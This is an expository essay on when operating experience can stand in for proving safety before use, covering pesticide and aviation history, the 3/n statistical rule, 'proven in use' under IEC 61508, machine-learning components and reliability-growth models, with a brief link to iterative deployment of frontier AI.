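# When operating experience can replace proof of safety before use, and whether it can for frontier AI

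## Two ways to establish safety: proof before use and learning in use

People responsible for a dangerous technology can establish its safety in two ways. They can provide a prior demonstration, which is evidence, produced before anyone uses the technology, that it meets a stated safety requirement. Or they can put the technology into use and correct what goes wrong, relying on operating experience, which is the record they keep of faults, near misses and accidents. Most technologies have had some of each, and disputes about a new one are often about how much prior demonstration to require.

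New medicines are a familiar example of proof before use. The manufacturer tests a medicine, a regulator compares the results with a standard, and pharmacies may not sell it until it passes. American farmers instead learned what pesticides did by using them, as *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes. In the 1870s they sprayed with almost no restriction, though nobody had shown that spraying was safe for bees. Beekeepers soon noticed damage to their hives. Orchardists needed the bees for pollination but doubted the complaint, so entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and saw a high percentage of the bees die. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly complied.

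The cargo door of the DC-10 airliner illustrates the basic terms. Its locking mechanism had a defect, or fault, which had no effect on most flights. When a door burst open in the air, that was a failure. Each flight was a demand, an occasion on which the door had to hold. The total number of flights or hours flown was the exposure, the amount of use over which a failure could have occurred. For other systems, engineers count exposure in miles or in requests to a computer. Exposure is the strongest evidence when it is independent, meaning that the outcome of one use doesn't already settle the outcome of another. After one flight that doesn't strain the latch, a thousand more like it add little evidence that the door is safe.

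A DC-10 door failed near Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, and the crew landed the aircraft. In 1974 another DC-10 lost its door near Paris and crashed. The Windsor failure was a precursor, an event that contains part of the sequence leading to an accident but stops short of one. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) reprints a recollection of a later interview in which the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, was asked how he could still consider the door safe. "Of course it is safe, we certified it," he replied. The certificate was meant to establish safety before use, and it was wrong. Operating experience had shown the error two years before the Paris crash, but the people who could have acted on it did too little.

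### Fly-fix-fly

Aviation engineers call learning in use "fly-fix-fly". According to *History of System Safety* (2018), designers built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until it crashed, and the designers fixed it and sent it up again. It is unclear who coined the phrase, but the practice is older than the 1940s. A textbook chapter, *The History of System Safety*, adds that the method worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly.

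In the mature form of learning in use, as Leveson describes it, investigators work out what caused an accident, engineers act to prevent another like it, and the fix eventually enters standards and regulations. She thinks this still works very well for airliners and nuclear plants, because their basic designs change slowly and lessons from one generation apply to the next. But when aircraft makers introduced something new, such as electronic flight controls, accident rates on the new aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of mistakes.

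Ballistic missiles showed how fly-fix-fly could break down even when it found the faults. The US Air Force fielded 71 Atlas F missiles, and within 18 months four had blown up in their silos during operational tests. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, without considering that a crew on a practice run would have to lower it again still fuelled. On the first attempt to do so, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped. Investigators found so many other deficiencies that repairing them would have cost too much, so the Air Force retired all its Atlas F missiles and hurried their successor, Minuteman, into service. Fly-fix-fly was also unsuitable because the Department of Defense could not accept even a first accident with nuclear weapons.

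These programmes gave rise to system safety, the discipline of identifying hazards during design and removing or controlling them before first use. The Air Force published the first military specification for it in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. By 1969 the Department of Defense required one for everything it bought.

### Evidence and repair

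Operating experience is both evidence of how safe a system is and a means of making it safer. Advocates of learning in use often conflate the two, though a system can have plenty of evidence and very little improvement, or the reverse.

The American nuclear industry had a good record of correcting problems in the 1980s, but its operating experience was weak evidence that its reactors were safe. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal. Morone and Woodhouse calculate that, for a reactor with two hundred people living within a mile, the goal implied a yearly probability of at most one in ten thousand for an accident killing one person, and at most one in a million for an accident killing a hundred. At exactly those rates, a hundred such reactors would together have the smaller accident about once a century and the larger one about once in ten thousand years. A few decades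 without either accident would be expected if the reactors met the goal, but might well also occur if the accident rates were several times higher than it allowed. The commission was also receiving thousands of reports of minor mishaps and flaws every year, and it repeatedly changed the rules on operator training, control panels and maintenance in response. Those changes could make reactors safer even though no one could measure how safe they had become.

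Road traffic is the opposite case. Econlib, an online economics library, puts American deaths in motor vehicle accidents at about 15 per 100,000 people a year. That figure is based on so much driving that nobody seriously doubts it, but knowing the rate does not lower it. In the 1980s, according to figures that Morone and Woodhouse cite, further highway safety measures would have cost as little as $140,000 per life saved, while one reactor modification cost $3 billion per life saved.

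Repair can even weaken the evidence, because the hours a system ran before engineers changed it were on a somewhat different system. A list of past repairs is also a poor estimate of the danger that remains. Leveson reports that the risk analysis for the 1999 launch of a Milstar military satellite covered only problems that had occurred on earlier launches. Analysts rated the preparation of certain software constants as low risk because that step had never caused trouble. It turned out to be a critical factor in the loss of the $800 million satellite and its $433 million launcher.

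### The case for trial and error

The best-known general argument for learning in use comes from Wildavsky (1979), a political scientist at Berkeley. Days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, he attacked the rule that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against error in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal *American Scientist*. He reasoned that people can do nothing new if they must first know how it will turn out, and that such a rule would have blocked the steam engine. Early models are rarely reliable, he argued, but users find the defects and later models include the corrections, so fewer trials leave more errors in place.

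He also argued that proving safety before use is expensive. People can imagine far more harms than have actually happened, and a developer who must rule out each one will spend enormously. Small firms drop out, which leaves the work to large organisations, and their uniform response to something unforeseen is likely to be both wrong and late. Refusing a technology doesn't remove risk either, because people go on using something else that has its own risks. He asked which other energy source was safer than nuclear power at a price people would pay.

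In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky developed this into a contrast between two strategies, anticipation and resilience. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his definitions. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. In an Econlib entry, he and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation works only if someone knows what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Wildavsky thought this knowledge was often impossible to get. Resilience, according to the entry, requires much less foresight but far more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, and organisations that can turn to a problem nobody expected.

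People who cite Wildavsky tend to leave out the limits he put on resilience. He wrote in 1979 that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He wanted precautions against the most likely and the most dangerous evils, with resilience to deal with whatever they missed, and he would have restricted nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply. He granted that only theory is left where experience is unsafe. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error might spread through a society and cause catastrophe, that society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In his 1988 book, Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

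He did not supply a usable test for telling one kind of danger from the other, and he admitted that the principles for balancing anticipation against resilience were not evident. His own guide was how far one trusts future generations to choose wisely, which is little help to a regulator deciding whether to approve a particular machine.

### When trial and error is tolerable

Morone and Woodhouse came closer to a test. They asked why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from five hazards: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another), ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. They had assumed that trial and error would be useless for chemicals, but changed their minds after studying the history of pesticides, where long delays had slowed learning without stopping it. Still, they concluded that ordinary trial and error works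 well only when the effects of errors are bearably mild and intelligible feedback arrives fairly promptly.

Either condition can fail. Feedback can come slowly, as it did with the insecticide DDT, where persuasive evidence against it took some twenty-five years to accumulate. Feedback can also come quickly and still be impossible to interpret. A police department that changes its patrols and then sees crime fall cannot tell whether the patrols, the economy or the weather caused the drop.

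In such cases, the two authors recommend changing the situation until trial and error becomes tolerable. They think it is a mistake to rely on analysis instead, as people are usually inclined to do, because a full analysis needs the information that is missing. If feedback is too slow, they suggest running several alternatives at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. If causes are hard to separate, they suggest pilot programmes that hold the other influences steady. If errors could be catastrophic, they would put protection in place before learning starts.

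Under that last instruction, regulators begin with precautions set for the worst credible case, even when a milder one is more likely. They may ban the riskiest uses, limit the scale of the rest, contain the effects of an accident, or design the system so that an error does not cause harm. Testing and monitored experience come next, and regulators tighten or loosen the precautions as they learn.

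Recombinant DNA research followed this order most closely. In the mid-1970s the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, prohibited six classes of experiment. It allowed the others only under containment, which included using organisms unlikely to establish themselves outside a laboratory. Researchers then tested worst cases. As test results accumulated and thousands of ordinary experiments caused no known harm to health, the agency dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Nuclear regulation, by contrast, grew stricter over time. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the hazards themselves, because those of recombinant DNA research were easier to contain and test.

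None of the five hazards in their history had caused a catastrophe in the United States, so the sample cannot separate good strategy from luck. They concede that luck, and harms yet to emerge, account for part of the record. The record was worse outside the United States. In 1984 a pesticide chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people. The two conditions are better supported than the history, because trial and error by definition requires someone to notice the error and still be able to correct it.

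### Three conditions

If errors are mild and feedback is prompt, operators can fix a system's faults as they use it. For that use to count as evidence of safety, there must also be enough of it to test the claim in question, and the hundred reactors had too little. Operating experience can therefore replace proof of safety before use to the extent that these three conditions hold.

- **Many units.** Enough copies of the system must be in use, often enough and independently enough, for exposure to build up at a rate that matters to the safety claim.
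- **Observable precursors.** Faults must show themselves in events that operators can detect and understand before the same faults cause an accident.
- **Survivable failures.** After a failure, the people responsible must still be able to investigate, repair and continue.

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, now appeal to this reasoning because they cannot show in advance how a model will behave across everything its users will ask of it. They therefore release models in steps and try to learn from each step, a practice called iterative deployment.

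## What a record without accidents proves

A few decades without a serious accident at a hundred American reactors could not show that the reactors met the safety goal of the 1980s. We can calculate how many decades would have been enough, starting from the chance that an unsafe system will run for a given time without a serious accident.

### The 3/n rule

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, it completes n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in a thousand demands therefore has a 37% chance of completing its first thousand without a failure, so completing a thousand is poor evidence that a system is any better than that. Its chance of completing three thousand is only 5%, so an engineer who sees a system do so has good reason to think its failure probability is lower than one in a thousand.

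The general rule comes from asking what value of p would make the clean record a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

In natural logarithms this is n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, then, the failure probability is at most about three divided by the number of clean demands. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of demands and a failure rate per hour in place of the failure probability. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for engineers. At 95% confidence, showing less than one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 clean demands, and showing less than one failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million clean hours.

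The goal allowed the larger accident at most once in a million reactor-years. Showing that the reactors met this goal at 95% confidence would take three million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years of running a hundred reactors.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the failure probability p, not an estimate of it. The true value may be far lower, or even zero, and we can't tell which from a clean record. The 95% means that if p were above the limit, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

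### A billion hours

The best-known requirement of this kind comes from civil aviation, where regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to log those hours, and about 150 years to reach 99% confidence.

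The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system failing at the required rate has about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. But if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly only 90 million hours in that time, and proving that a system meets the requirement would take 33 times as many.

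The test can also reject good systems. A system that exactly meets the requirement will average three failures in three billion hours, so it has only a one-in-twenty chance of having none. A system ten times better than required would still have at least one failure about a quarter of the time.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about laboratory testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in ten billion hours. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for a single failure. With ten copies, about as many as anyone can afford because the equipment is so expensive, the wait would be 114,000 years. With ten thousand copies, it would be 114 years. A proper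 test would take even longer, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Testers can shorten the wait if they can run the system faster than it runs in service. This works for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need 16 days to check a system that receives one input a month, and 16 months to check one that receives an input a day. Faster testing doesn't help with a flight control computer, which already handles at least ten inputs every second.

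Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the redundant parts fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can confirm that they do. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would rate the system more than 300 times safer than it is. In an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

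### The odds of another clean run

The 3/n rule puts a limit on the failure rate, but a passenger wants to know the chance that the next flight will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that chance with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it using the record.

Call the failure rate λ. A system with that rate runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). An observer with no prior belief treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, high values have become less plausible, because they would probably have produced a failure by then, and the observer now weights each value by t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of a further t clean hours over those weights gives

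t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another ten hours is 99%, but this falls to about one in eleven for another 10,000 hours and about one in a thousand for another million. A system needs a record of a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of another billion.

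This agrees with the 3/n rule. Under the same weights, the probability that λ is greater than 3/t₀ is exactly e⁻³, or 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the starting point is rather unrealistic, since people who have built a flight computer believe something about it before they switch it on. They then supposed that a system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours and has run for 1,000 without failure, and asked what an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude that it meets the requirement. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a 45.8% probability that the system would last a million hours. In another, the observer had to start at 49.9%, so the 1,000 hours added almost nothing.

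A short record without failures is weak evidence that a system is very safe, because a mediocre system would probably have produced the same record. A system that fails on average once in a million hours has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 hours without failure. One that fails once in ten thousand hours still has a 90% chance. The record is strong evidence against a really bad system, because one that fails once in a hundred hours would complete 1,000 hours only once in about 22,000 attempts. But anyone who is nearly certain after such a short test that a system fails only once in a million hours must have been nearly certain before it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, limits the prior belief to what the observer can defend.

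### Whether good methods can supply the belief

Engineers usually justify their prior belief by pointing to how they built the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a development method's past successes can support. They treat each product as a trial, which succeeds if the product really achieves the required reliability. An observer who starts with no view of the method's success rate, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should give the next product a probability of success of

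(n + 1)/(n + 2)

The reasoning is the same as for hours. The observer starts by treating every success rate s between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then weights each by sⁿ after n successes. The weighted average is the probability that the next product succeeds. After five successes it is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the method fails on the sixth product. After twenty it is 21/22. A method would need 998 successes in a row to reach 99.9%.

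Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the new project as the same kind of trial as the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire control system. It is also hard to know that past products succeeded, because only an enormous amount of use can demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Combining a long failure-free test with a method's good track record gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect a dramatic improvement.

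Civil aviation relies on good development methods anyway. Its guidance for airborne software, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, prescribes how developers should write and check software but sets no failure probability for it. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that this gave far less assurance than was needed. Daniels and Tudor defend the practice in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) by pointing to nearly 30 years of service. More than 27,000 commercial jets were flying when they wrote, and they knew of no passenger aircraft destroyed because software developed under the guidance had failed to implement its requirements correctly.

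Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive and that some systems may well have achieved ultra-high reliability. But they observe that citing thirty years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and an incomplete one. Its defenders would have to show that most systems met the billion-hour requirement, and that they met it because their developers followed the guidance. Only then could they estimate the probability that the next aircraft type will meet it too. Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument, because massive use after certification can't show what anyone was entitled to believe beforehand.

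The record also depends on what Daniels and Tudor count as a failure. They leave out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe, and they place both Boeing 737 MAX crashes in that group. This is a sensible way to judge programmers, but passengers need a record that includes these accidents too.

### Twenty years on

Littlewood and Strigini judged in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that their basic message still held. Some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the system at Sizewell B, an earlier British plant.

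They also pointed out that they had never ruled out supporting a claim better than one failure in ten thousand or a hundred thousand demands, though many people had cited them as saying so. The failure rate an engineer can support depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Since 1993, cheaper computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. With so many tests, sample size matters less, and the main doubts are whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly.

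Littlewood and Strigini said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. They would also treat good development practice as evidence for a different claim, that the software contains no faults. Careful checking can make that more probable without showing how often a faulty program would fail. The distinction is useful for systems with long lives, because a program without faults won't fail however long it runs, whereas with even a tiny failure rate, the chance of a failure grows over time.

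A record without failures can support more modest claims. Sizewell B's main protection system runs on software, but other protections back it up, including a separate hard-wired system. The designers could therefore set the software a requirement low enough to test, which was to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met this requirement. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, while 99% confidence takes about 4,600.

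### What the calculation takes for granted

All these results depend on four conditions: the system does not change, its use does not change, demands are independent, and someone notices every failure.

Even a repair can restart the count of operating hours. Daniels and Tudor say that the count returns to zero when there is a new software version, or when the same version runs on different hardware, unless someone can justify keeping the old hours.

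Changes in use are harder to spot. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a real case, in which a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without failure while the signal was present would not have revealed the problem. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the mix of inputs in the new use must be identical, not just similar, to the mix in the record. For instance, a rare combination of inputs switches some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their critical job. A new use that differed from the old one only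 by including that combination would produce failures that did not appear in the record.

Demands stop being independent when a system carries something over from one to the next. Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that counts its own runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows, so it succeeds 65,535 times in a row and then is certain to fail. Restarting a system doesn't always clear its memory. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory untouched at start-up to help it generate random numbers. Demands also stop being independent when they share a cause of failure. If they come in batches of a hundred that all succeed or all fail together, 3,000 demands without a failure count as only thirty, and the limit on the failure probability rises from one in a thousand to about one in ten.

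The smaller the share of failures that operators notice, the less a record without failures proves. If they notice only half, such a record limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/n, so the true rate could be as high as 6/n. If they notice one in ten, it could be 30/n. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require that every failure be detected, including any hidden by another fault.

Daniels and Tudor conclude from their examples that treating software runs as independent trials with a constant failure probability is fundamentally flawed, except in special cases such as a simple interlock with no memory. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples don't meet the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because anyone assessing a program that depends on the date should sample all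 the dates on which it will run. They think the conditions are plausible for a reactor protection system, where a year may pass between demands.

Both sides accept that the formula fails when its conditions don't hold, so they disagree less than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor's examples are still a useful warning, because on 28 February 2020 the log of the program with the leap-year fault would have looked just like the log of a sound program. Since nobody can confirm the conditions from a clean record, the argument that they hold has to rest on knowledge of the design and its surroundings.

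### "Proven in use"

Industrial safety standards make these conditions formal requirements. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. An annex, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives the failure-free operating history that software needs for each level. The last column of the table below converts the hours into calendar time for a thousand units running continuously.

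| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One in 100 million to one in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 340 years |
| 3 | One in 10 million to one in 100 million hours | 300 million | About 34 years |
| 2 | One in a million to one in 10 million hours | 30 million | About 3.4 years |
| 1 | One in 100,000 to one in a million hours | 3 million | About 4 months |

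These figures are for the strict end of each band. Showing that a system falls within the band or does better takes a tenth as many hours.

The standard also lets a company use a component that wasn't developed or assessed under its rules, if the component is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns that the requirements are very demanding and lists the minimum evidence. To show that the component hasn't changed, the user needs records of its firmware revisions and evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality and configuration. To show that the use hasn't changed, the user needs evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable. Recorded hours in use show how much exposure the component has had. To show that failures would be noticed, the user needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates dangerous failures from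 safe ones, and must review the data regularly. The list has no separate entry for independence, so a user could provide everything on it and still count the same evidence many times.

The mathematics assumes that use stays the same, but the standard is more lenient. According to the automation company Omron, it requires the previous conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close", with analysis and testing to cover any difference. This is reasonable, since no two factories are identical, but it means that part of the case for safety rests on engineering judgement rather than on hours of operation.

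Ladkin and Littlewood found that developers often want to skip that part and "put in the numbers". They describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a level 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, roughly three times what the formula requires for entry to level 3. But an operating system's behavior depends on what has happened since it started, so one trial is an entire session from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system received during the session, including the order and timing. Hardly any session will repeat exactly. To use the formula, the client would have to show that future sessions will follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could.

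### Components that learn

Machine-learning components make most of these conditions harder to meet. The main international guidance, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that if developers keep improving a model, its behaviour moves steadily away from the behaviour they tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. Retraining a component on data from its operation can also make it worse in rare situations, because common cases dominate that data. The component could then build up a long record without accidents on ordinary inputs while becoming less safe on unusual ones.

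Memory is another difficulty, because Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions suit software that handles each demand independently of earlier ones. IEC 61508 lists such "stateless" design among its recognised techniques. An annex to the technical report, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), marks that technique as not appropriate for AI elements but gives no reason. This seems too broad, since a trained network with fixed settings that classifies one image at a time is stateless, although a component that keeps learning or carries information from one input to the next is not.

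The technical report suggests how "proven in use" might be adapted for AI, and *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the proposal. The proposal covers only specific products with clearly restricted functions. The user must document the conditions of use, including settings and human factors that could trigger faults, and use an effective reporting system to show that the dangerous failure rate is below the required limit. An impact analysis must then show that any differences between the old and new conditions will not introduce dangerous faults.

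The impact analysis is probably the hardest part for a learned component. An engineer can read a conventional program to see whether a change in its inputs matters. But a trained model's rules come from data, and Flehmig and colleagues note that this makes its behaviour hard to understand and its faults hard to find. They consider it an open question whether "proven in use" can be applied directly to AI.

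Another response is to keep re-examining the safety case after the component enters service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in a machine-learning component's safety argument while the component runs, because such components work in complex and changing environments. Unlike the 3/n rule, this approach does not require a fixed system in a fixed setting. It uses operating experience to keep checking whether the original argument still holds.

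Flehmig and colleagues avoided the problem in their own design by keeping the AI out of the safety function. The AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship during refuelling, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown, independent of the AI, stops the refuelling when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn.

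## How finding and fixing faults makes a system safer

The 3/n rule applies to a system that has not been changed and has not yet failed. Most complex systems do fail in early use, and their operators repair them. A successful repair removes a fault and lowers the failure rate. Engineers call this reliability growth. They have modelled it since the 1960s, mainly to estimate how reliable a system has become and how much more testing it needs.

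### Frequent faults go first

A program enters use with faults, each of which causes failures at its own rate until engineers remove it. Suppose one fault causes a failure every 100 hours on average and another every 100,000 hours. After 1,000 hours of use, the frequent fault has almost certainly caused a failure, and engineers have removed it. The rare fault has a 99% chance of still being there.

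Early repairs therefore come quickly and remove a lot of the failure rate, while later ones come slowly and remove little. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with data from the testing of a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after the 40th failure, the 50th, and so on up to the 130th. These are four of their ten results:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
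|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Between the 40th and 70th failures, 30 repairs took about 9,800 units of test time and lowered the failure rate by 12 failures per 10,000 units. Between the 100th and 130th, another 30 repairs took 32,300 units and lowered it by 3.4. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their other work.

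### The power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed a regularity in test records for aircraft accessories. He divided the total test time by the number of failures so far, and plotted the result against test time with both axes logarithmic. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which means that

T/F(T) = K × T^α

Here T is the total test time, F(T) is the number of failures by then, and K is a constant that reflects how reliable the system was at the start. The exponent α measures how fast reliability grows, and is zero if repairs aren't improving it.

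A decade later Crow turned this into a probability model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the Crow-AMSAA model is the standard one in American defence procurement. It gives the failure rate λ at time T as

λ(T) = μβT^(β − 1)

The constant μ sets the scale, and β is 1 − α. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. The current mean time between failures is 1/λ(T), which equals T/(βF(T)). When β is below 1, this is longer than the average over the whole test, because the average includes failures from faults that engineers have since removed.

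In an example from *Duane plots*, part of the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours of testing, or once every 188 hours on average. The fitted α is 0.437, so the estimated mean time between failures at the end of the test is 1,500/(0.563 × 8), or 333 hours. Such estimates are rough when there are few failures. For a similar test with ten failures, NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives an estimate of 310 hours at the end of the test, with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549 hours.

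In almost all such tests, across many industries, α lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.6 is close to the best anyone achieves. When α is 0.6, making a system ten times more reliable takes about 46 times as much total testing. At 0.5 it takes 100 times as much, and at 0.3 more than 2,000 times.

For the command and control system, the first and last rows of the table give

α = ln(1,054/289) / ln(74,364/6,380) ≈ 0.53

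That is a good rate of growth, but even if it continued, reaching a mean time to failure of one million units would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ units of testing, about 400,000 times as much as the testers had done. Littlewood and Strigini don't give the unit of time, but even if it were a second, the testing would take about a thousand years.

This extrapolation is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extends a trend fitted over a fourfold improvement to one of almost a thousandfold. The National Research Council's panel declined to support using growth models for prediction without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that their predictions fail beyond the very near future.

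### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Edward Adams of IBM collected the best-known evidence on how much fault rates differ, using failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. That share ranged from 31% to 34% across the products, according to his figures as reprinted in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990).

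Cobb and Mills use the figures to compare the value of different repairs. The rarest faults, which a typical user would meet less than once in about 1,500 years, accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures that user would see. The most frequent faults accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures.

Real use finds faults roughly in proportion to the trouble they cause. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's IBM data that a repair prompted by testing that imitates real use improves the mean time to failure 21 times as much as one prompted by testing every path through a program equally. But one user can't learn much about the rare faults in that data. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about once a year across 5,000 machines, so IBM could find such faults only because it had so many customers.

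Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, offer an explanation for why failure rates vary so widely between faults. A program reaches a given piece of code only if a series of decisions leads there. If a fault lies behind 20 decisions, each with even odds, the program runs the faulty code about once in a million executions. Multiplying many such odds together produces rates that differ enormously from fault to fault. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, whose faults were already documented. The failure rates came close to the predicted log-normal distribution. Estimates they cite for large IBM and Stratus products imply that, even without the most extreme 5% of faults, the most frequent fault causes failures between 20,000 and nearly a million times as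 often as the rarest.

### A worst-case bound

A fitted growth curve predicts reliability poorly over the long term because the failure rates of undiscovered faults are unknown. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) therefore assumes that every fault has the worst rate it could have. This gives an upper limit on the expected failure rate, using only the initial number of faults and the time in use.

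Their argument assumes that engineers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, that removing it doesn't change the rates of the others, and that the way people use the system stays the same. A fault with failure rate λ is still there after time T with probability e^(−λT). While it remains, it adds λ to the system's failure rate, so its expected contribution is

λe^(−λT)

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare fault also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst rate in between, we set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

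e^(−λT) × (1 − λT) = 0

The worst rate is therefore λ = 1/T. A fault with that rate contributes 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and no other rate gives a larger contribution. For N faults, the expected failure rate after time T is at most

N/(eT)

The table below shows the contribution of a single fault after a million hours of use.

| Average time between failures from this fault | Chance it is still there | Expected failures per billion hours |
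|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 10 |

A system that starts with 100 faults and runs for a million hours has an expected failure rate of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 27,000 hours. Lowering that limit to one failure in a billion hours would take 37 billion hours of use and repair.

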